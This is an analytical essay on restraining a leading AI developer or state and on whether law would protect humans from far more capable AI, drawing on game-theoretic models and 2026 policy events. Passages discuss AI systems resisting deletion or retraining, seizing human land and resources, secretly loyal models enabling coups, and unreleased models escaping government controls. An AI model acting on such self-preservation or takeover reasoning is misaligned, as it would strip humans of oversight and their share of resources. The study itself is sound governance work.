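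Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that developers could easily game the measure. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push them towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because it can make a model more capable without improving its text prediction. The two companies disagree more about which measure to use than about whether one is needed.

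### What would a leader lose by leaving?

The proposals differ a good deal in what would happen to a developer that ignored them.

| Proposal | Who would measure | Who would enforce | What a leader would lose by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company and an outside auditor | Nobody | Goodwill in Washington |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators | Nobody, unless a law required it | The trust of staff and customers |
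| OpenAI's thresholds | Not settled | Not settled | Its rivals' restraint |
| A federal law | Evaluators and a regulator | The regulator and the courts | Permission to release its models |

Under OpenAI's proposal, the main penalty for exceeding the limit would be that the other developers stopped observing it too. This penalty is weak against a developer that is far ahead, because rivals still below the limit can't respond by going past it. In the earlier example of repeated dealings, a party could gain 10 by breaking a rule and would then lose 2 in every later period, worth 18 in total at δ = 0.9. If its rivals need five extra periods to reach the limit, the loss is worth only 18 × 0.9⁵, or about 10.6. If they need six, it is worth about 9.6, which is less than the 10 gained by breaking the rule.

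A leading company that broke its word could presumably also lose talented researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in these practices. But the risk of losing researchers restrains a company only while it needs them, and it may need them less as AI does more of the research. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude has led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development since August and played some part in over 90 per cent.

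In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts Anthropic's whole strategy of leading by example. Anthropic does this partly by staying at the front of the race, which he says encourages others to race too, and he considers even its best practices badly inadequate.

### Would a pact between developers be legal?

Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals who promised each other to improve their products more slowly could easily break this law.

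Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society whose engineers refused to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court replied that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not justify their agreement on the grounds that competition itself was dangerous.

There are good reasons for antitrust laws. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. If AI developers agreed to slow down, outsiders could find it hard to tell whether the agreement gave safety research time to catch up or just spared the companies the expense of competing.

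Antitrust law also affects whether a pact would last, because courts generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements. Developers that made one without the government's approval would have to punish any breach themselves, as states do under anarchy.

A developer can legally slow down on its own, as OpenAI did in September. Sharing safety research and working together on technical standards probably carry less legal risk for developers than agreeing on a speed limit. Congress could exempt a particular agreement from antitrust law, or impose the limit itself so that developers would not need an agreement.

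### The bills before Congress

Congress had not passed any such law by early December, but its members had put forward three major proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
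- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. At that pace, 18 months would bring as much progress as three years used to, so the regulator might begin by overseeing systems that its founding law did not anticipate.

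Anthropic had circulated a weaker draft, which Politico published in October. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that catastrophe was imminent, and it would have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates criticised it, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was not precise enough, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

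It is hard to say whether a regulator or a judge should act first. The letter of 12 June would have been much harder to send if a judge had to approve each order in advance. But officials might be unable to prove imminent danger when most of the evidence is inside the company. A regulator could instead block a model for a few days on its own authority and then have to justify the decision to a judge, under published criteria. This would let the regulator act quickly while limiting its power over the company.

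### Could a developer's own institutions restrain it?

Until Congress acts, the checks inside a company matter more. Anthropic's are unusually elaborate. Its October filing to sell shares to the public describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects a majority of the board. Trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, so they have less reason than investors to favour speed over safety. But the seven founders, through a company they own, hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. They keep this vote even if they give away most of their wealth, and lose it only if the number of founders in that company stays below three for 90 days (Fortune, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

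This should protect Anthropic from shareholders who want it to take more risks. It is less clear how well it would restrain the founders. A board that the trust had chosen could presumably dismiss the chief executive without his consent, which is the kind of check Pettit wants. But the filing allows for amendments to the trust's powers. If the founders' share could decide such an amendment, the check would depend partly on the people it is meant to restrain. The trustees also have to learn about a problem in time and be willing to act. Nobody outside the company elects them, so they are not a substitute for a court.

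A board can fail to control a chief executive even when it has the legal power to dismiss him. The board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI had that power and used it to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board was gone. The staff had this leverage because the company could not function without them. If AI did most of the work, employees would lose that leverage, whether they wanted to rescue a chief executive or stop one. A chief executive could then perhaps seize power with only a handful of helpers.

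### When the strongest models stay inside

A developer far ahead might stop selling its best models. Musk suggested something like this in reply to Amodei. He doubted research would slow down but thought companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

On 24 November Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were hard to control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and said it might slow down or hold models back.

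An internal model would be harder for criminals to misuse and for rivals to copy, but it would also escape most of the controls that the government used or considered in 2026. The June order restricted access by foreigners, the secret framework applies before a release, and the MONITOR Act would require approval for a release. A developer that never released its best model might not trigger any of them. It could still use the model to build a better one, and its lead could grow without showing up in any public benchmark. (Anthropic's lead with Mythos Preview was at least public enough for others to measure, and it lasted only months.)

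Evaluators inside the company would help because they could examine a model during training. But they can warn the public only if they are allowed to publish what they find. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced the conclusions about risk in METR's report on the company. Banking supervisors, whom Amodei mentions as a precedent, also keep many secrets, but they report to an authority that can close the bank.

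### Two opposite worries

Some people fear that a company could escape the law, and others that a government could take over the company and use its systems against everybody else. The events of 2026 more immediately support the fear of a government takeover. The government withdrew a company's products by letter, negotiated their return in private and reportedly gained a say over some of OpenAI's customers. The fear that a company could escape the law rests more on forecasts, though developers' alarm at their own unreleased models makes it harder to dismiss.

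Some remedies for one problem would make the other worse. The power to switch off any model without giving reasons is useful against a lawless company, but an official could also use it to extort a company's help. Strong legal protection for developers would prevent that extortion, but it could also shelter a developer that had become dangerous. Published criteria, evaluators who report to more than one body, and courts that can rule against either side would help with both problems, at least while the government still had to obey its courts.

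People in other countries would gain much less from this. At the G7 summit in June, during the shutdown of Anthropic's models, President Macron warned that economies building on American AI would suffer if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. Even if an American court held both the developer and the president to American law, either could still lawfully withdraw a service that foreigners depend on.

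## Where do comparisons with human societies fail?

Strong countries often protect foreigners who have no vote there and no way to retaliate. Younger people generally don't seize pensioners' houses, though few pensioners could stop them by force. If law protects weak people in these cases, it might also protect weak states from a dominant one, or humans from AI systems far more capable than themselves. Whether it would depends on why law protects the weak among humans, and on whether those reasons would still apply if one party had a decisive capability advantage.

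### Humans as retirees

The economist Robin Hanson makes the hopeful comparison on his blog, Overcoming Bias, where he likens living with vastly more capable robots to retiring to another country. A sensible retiree wouldn't want the locals to be weak or stupid, and wouldn't much care whether they shared her values. She would want low prices, people she liked and protection from theft. Hanson thinks humans should want much the same from robots. Humans would have few skills left to sell, but they could live on income from what they already owned.

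He makes this conditional on the robots using the same law among themselves as with humans. A robot that robbed a human would then weaken the rules that protect its own savings. A dominant state could have a similar reason to respect foreigners' patents and bonds if its own citizens relied on the same courts.

Hanson thinks there are economic reasons not to kill retirees and take their property, so their protection doesn't depend on kindness. In Overcoming Bias' *Retiring Humans*, he describes giving a talk to about 70 retired people, many of whom thought that only empathy stops the rest of us. One economic reason, according to Assadi's *The case for AI property rights*, is that people hesitate to rob others even when it would be easy, because each fears being next if robbery becomes normal. Assadi wants AI systems to own property so that they too would have something to lose.

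Hanson argues in *Seek Peace, Not Values* (Overcoming Bias) that shared values matter less for peace than most people expect. He says our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew, but trade, contracts, law and treaties now let very different people live together, as long as they know what behaviour to expect from each other and can translate each other's languages.

Hanson is not certain this will work. In his book *The Age of Em*, about a society of computer copies of human minds, he calls a peaceful retirement for humans a "reasonable hope". Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist, replied on Econlib (2016) that the argument was much weaker than it looked.

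### When would trade pay better than war?

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses game theory to argue that contract and property rights could keep the peace between humans and AI systems. Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company would normally delete or retrain a system whose goals differed from its own, so a capable system would have reason to resist. Threatening to punish the system would do little to deter it, since it already expects to lose everything.

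They represent this situation with the following payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side is peaceful, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. If the other side attacks, fighting back brings 1,000 instead of 0. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have preferred peace.

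A right not to be deleted might not be enough to change this. Suppose humans still make AI systems work for them but treat them somewhat better, so that the AIs get 1,500 and the humans 3,500. The AIs would rather obey than fight for 1,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999 in the original game, there would be too little to divide, because the AIs would need more than 1,000 to obey and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone. Treating AIs better would also leave humans with less, so the AIs would have reason to doubt that the better treatment would last.

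Trade makes both sides better off. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. A court could enforce that contract, but not one in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because the victim could not sue afterwards. If each such trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, which is more than either could get by attacking.

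Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace is still not guaranteed. If one side expects an attack, its best response is to attack too. When all future trade is worth 5,001, a one-in-1,000 chance of an attack is enough to make attacking the better choice. When it is worth 10,000, each side should keep trading unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above 83 per cent. They want humans to show that they intend to cooperate by granting these rights while AI systems are still weak.

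The model leaves out discounting, and Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. This is wrong if the parties discount the future too heavily. With a discount factor of δ per deal, trading forever is worth 3/(1−δ), so at δ = 0.99 the total can't exceed 300, however many deals follow. Trade beats attacking only if δ is above 0.9994. If the parties make one deal a day, this means valuing next year's payoffs at least about 80 per cent as much as this year's, which is plausible, but if they make one deal a year, almost nobody would be patient enough.

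The model also gives the winner of a war only one payoff, but in reality the winner could keep using the land, factories and computers it captured. If these earned the winner 3 in each later period, the total gains from trade would never match those from war. Peace therefore depends on humans contributing something that AIs could not produce equally well with the humans' resources.

Most importantly, Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems of moderate power. They accept that rights would make no difference to a system that could reliably overpower humanity while losing little, which is the AI equivalent of a decisive capability advantage. In another of their examples, each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. Each side would expect to end up with 40 per cent, so both would accept any peaceful division that gave them more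 than that. If the AIs had a 99 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 1 per cent of resources, they would expect about 98 per cent, and humans could bargain for 2 per cent at most.

In the vastly richer world that Hanson imagines, a 2 per cent share might give humans a comfortable retirement. But that share would shrink towards zero as the AIs' chance of winning a war rose and the cost of war fell. Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that strategic models of conflict don't apply when humans step on ant-hills.

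Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support their view of moderately powerful AI, but offer little evidence about parties that have nothing to fear from each other.

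### The city governed by mice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI deny that Hanson's condition would hold. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AI systems could respect one another's property and still take ours. A man who collects eggs from his hens doesn't get a reputation as a thief, and his neighbours don't worry that he will rob them next. Humans never recognised the property rights of dodos, and until fairly recently they often ignored those of people from other cultures.

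Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. The mice make all the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it, and the human residents are supposed to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares can't say when or how this arrangement would end, but they are confident that the humans would soon hold nearly all the power.

AI systems might also have ways to trust one another that humans can't use. They could inspect each other's minds for dishonest plans, or jointly build a new system to represent them both. Humans could not safely join such a deal because they could not tell whether the proposed design would cheat them. Yudkowsky and Soares also think a single AI might defeat all its competitors, in which case it would not need law among equals.

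Human history gives considerable support to the view that a group can exclude others from the law and still maintain it among its own members. In 1860 American courts enforced contracts among slaveholders while nearly four million people were enslaved. A dominant state could also draw such a line by nationality, without needing to know what anyone thinks. The American export-control order of June 2026 restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in this way.

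The Portuguese Inquisition, which Salib and Goldstein mention, supports both sides. It seized the property of rich merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants in general, because they could not recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower. So robbing one group frightened others, as Assadi would predict. But the inquisitors kept going, because they gained the property while other people bore most of the losses.

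The mouse city is less convincing as a forecast. Mice did not design the humans who live there, but developers have some influence over what AI systems value. Systems that cared about human law for its own sake might uphold it even when they could safely ignore it. Relying on this, however, would undermine Hanson's claim that law matters more than values. As one of his readers commented, if we can build robots to value obeying the law, we can presumably give them other values too, such as non-violence.

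### Rough equality of mind

Hobbes based his case for law on people's nearly equal ability to kill one another. Hume added in *Of the Original Contract* that people are also nearly equal in mental powers before education, and concluded that they could at first have come under authority only by their own consent.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence* (2011), predicted that AI would end the rough equality of intelligence among people. An English speaker can learn French, but the most intelligent minds might one day speak languages that others could never learn, which would shut most people out of collective decisions. If rich people could buy more intelligence and use it to become richer, the gap would keep growing. Hibbard thought the greatest danger was superior intelligence serving corruptible humans. He expected people to demand safeguards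 against AI taking over, but thought politics would probably favour an alliance between AI and the wealthy and powerful.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains how a large gap in intelligence could weaken several checks on power at once. Central bankers know more about money than legislators do, but legislators can hire economists, see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and replace them. If the bank is secretive, the other checks still work. But if legislators could no longer judge the bank's performance, all the checks would weaken together, because legislators would not know what to ask or whether to dismiss anyone.

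Weaker parties might also choose to give up control. Rost imagines a superhuman system with authority over one limited field. If it did better than human institutions, legislatures might reasonably put it in charge of a second field and then a third. Each step would be lawful, but eventually people might be unable to govern without it.

All this applies most strongly to AI systems acting for themselves. Even for those systems, Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that no human could follow. In 2016 a Wisconsin court let judges consult software that estimated whether offenders would commit further crimes, even though its maker kept the method secret. That software was fairly simple, so disclosing the method would have solved the problem. Better tools for interpreting AI might also make some superhuman reasoning easier to check.

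The comparison with human societies fails only partly when the leader is a state or company that uses AI. The people who run it still have human minds, and others can recognise greed or ambition in them. Rivals can also use their own AI to examine the leader's claims, though this would help less if their systems were far behind or if the leader were the only seller of such systems.

### Guards who can refuse

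A ruler usually has much less physical strength than his subjects combined. Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, concludes from this that government rests on opinion. Even an Egyptian sultan or a Roman emperor who drove his subjects "like brute beasts" had to persuade his guards to follow him. Fear alone can't be enough, because a man can frighten a country only if other people already obey him.

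This check has stopped rulers who seemed to have overwhelming force. Soviet hardliners formally controlled the army and the security service when they tried to seize power in August 1991. But members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove this check. A head of state or chief executive could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside a developer could give its models secret loyalties, which might go undetected while the government and army adopted the models. Or a small group could keep for itself the best systems for planning, hacking and designing weapons. The report recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden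 loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems.

Replacing people with copies of one model also makes refusal less likely. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, each of whom has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing. There is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will refuse. If 20 copies of the same AI do the job and always make the same choice, the chance is only 10 per cent. (A law-following AI might refuse more reliably than a human officer, unless its owner retrained it.)

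Of the failures discussed here, the replacement of soldiers affects human rulers most directly, because it would free them from dependence on their own supporters. But even in Hume's account, the emperor's need for his guards' support protected the guards more than anyone else, and he could still treat his other subjects like animals. Soldiers who would never fire on their own people have often been willing to invade a foreign country, so weak states would lose less from the replacement of soldiers than the dominant state's own citizens would.

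An AI system acting for itself has no soldiers to persuade. But until robots could do the work, it would still need humans to run power stations, repair its computers and make new chips. Those people could refuse to help once they understood what it was doing.

### Workers and trading partners

The strong often spare the weak because they want their labour or goods. Salib and Goldstein think this reason could still hold even if AI became better than humans at every task. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty takes a full hour but charges $300. Alice hires Betty because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500. Betty has a comparative advantage in doing the taxes because she gives up less by doing them, even though she is slower.

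Whether humans would be in Betty's position depends on what AI systems are short of. If computer chips are scarce, an AI might pay humans to maintain its machines rather than use computing time to control repair robots, and humans don't need advanced chips to live. But if energy is scarce, the AI could save it by doing the work itself, and humans would be competing with it for something they need to survive.

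Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that trade will pay enough to live on. In *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, charlesd353 gives the example of horses, whose numbers have fallen. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, however, argues that humans are far from perfect substitutes for AI, so they can specialise and become more productive through trade. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* adds that the theory shows both sides gain from trade, but not how they divide the gains.

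The theory also assumes that trade is voluntary. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that the stronger party may have no need to trade if it can force the weaker one to work or take its resources. The post quotes Yudkowsky's observation that Europeans took Native Americans' land instead of leaving it to them and growing rich through trade, because the land could be worth more than the labour of the people living on it.

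Suppose an AI system earns 10 a year by trading with a village but could earn 50 a year by seizing the village's land and using it itself. If it values income next year at 0.9 of the same income this year, the extra 40 a year is worth 400 in total. The AI would lose by seizing the land if the conflict cost it 1,000, but it would gain if its advantage cut that cost to 100. A dominant state with enough robots could make the same calculation about a weaker country.

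The comparison therefore fails both for AI systems and for the people who use them. A secure ruler would no longer have Olson's reason to limit taxes, because a government that got its income from its own machines would lose little if its subjects stopped working. Hanson's argument holds even if humans lose their jobs, since his retirees live on their property. But they would depend entirely on the machines' reasons for respecting that property.

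### Rulers who die

Many policies that nobody dared to challenge have ended when the ruler died. Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and later that month his successors announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners. The Soviet state remained a dictatorship, but different people ran it.

An AI system need never have a successor. Hobbes thought that even the weakest man could kill the strongest through a secret plot. A similar plot against an AI system might destroy one copy and change nothing, because its owner, or the system itself, can store copies in many places. People ruled by such a system could not hope to outlive it, as they can a human ruler, and its goals could stay the same indefinitely.

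A human ruler who uses AI will still die, unless AI finds a way to prevent ageing. But he could leave behind AI police and soldiers trained to carry out his instructions, and his heirs might be unable to change them. This would make less difference to a state or company with a stable constitution, which already outlives its leaders. Its protection comes from replacing those leaders regularly, and AI would threaten that mainly if an incumbent used it to stay in office.

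Subjects would benefit in one way from a ruler who never died. He would have more reason to protect future income because there would be no uncertain succession, which Olson blamed for autocracies' poor economic record.

### Coalitions that change

The fear of being next that Assadi describes is strongest where alliances keep changing. A farmer may side with factory owners on taxes but oppose them on trade. If he helps the factory owners rob the shopkeepers, the shopkeepers may later help the factory owners rob him. Anyone who might end up on the losing side has a reason to want rules that apply to everyone.

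That reason weakens when an obvious and permanent line separates the strong from the weak. Hanson sees this danger and wants to make the line matter less by having humans and robots live intermingled and use the same institutions, so that many alliances include both. Enslaved Americans eventually gained allies among free people, who had votes and an army. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that humans might similarly find protectors among several independent AI systems.

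Goldstein gives another reason such alliances and truces could be hard to maintain. Human enemies often limit a war by agreeing to spare each other's cities or civilians, or by treating a border as a stopping point. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, so the two sides would have fewer obvious limits to agree on. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems their own territory and letting them take part in democratic politics, but this would also give them more power.

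A state with a decisive capability advantage needn't fear becoming the next target, whatever coalitions other states form. But coalitions inside it could keep changing. A party that expected to lose the next election might want courts that restrained the government, and might even defend foreigners if some of its voters had family or business abroad. A leader with loyal machines could end this competition between parties by refusing to leave office. If a single AI system held the advantage, there might be no factions at all.

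### While the leader still needs other people

All these comparisons are much more reliable before a lead becomes decisive. The people who run today's leading states and developers are mortal, disagree with one another, and need soldiers, engineers and voters. Hanson pointed out in reply to Chalmers that what any system can make depends on the price of its inputs, and therefore on the whole world economy. The most advanced chips require machines from the Netherlands and factories in Taiwan, so even a government with the best AI could lose a great deal by making enemies there.

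Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to make this dependence last. Governments could forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, or from getting better at jobs that humans still do best. They could also prepare to cripple advanced chip production if AI systems attacked, much as nuclear powers prepare to retaliate. Humans could manage without such chips more easily than AI systems could. A weaker state might make a similar threat against a dominant one, but only while it controlled part of the supply chain.

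The leader might stop depending on some groups before others. A government could automate its police long before it could make every part of an advanced chip at home. Its citizens would then lose much of their power to resist it, while foreign suppliers would keep some of theirs. If it mastered chip-making first, foreigners could no longer put much pressure on it, but its soldiers could still refuse orders.
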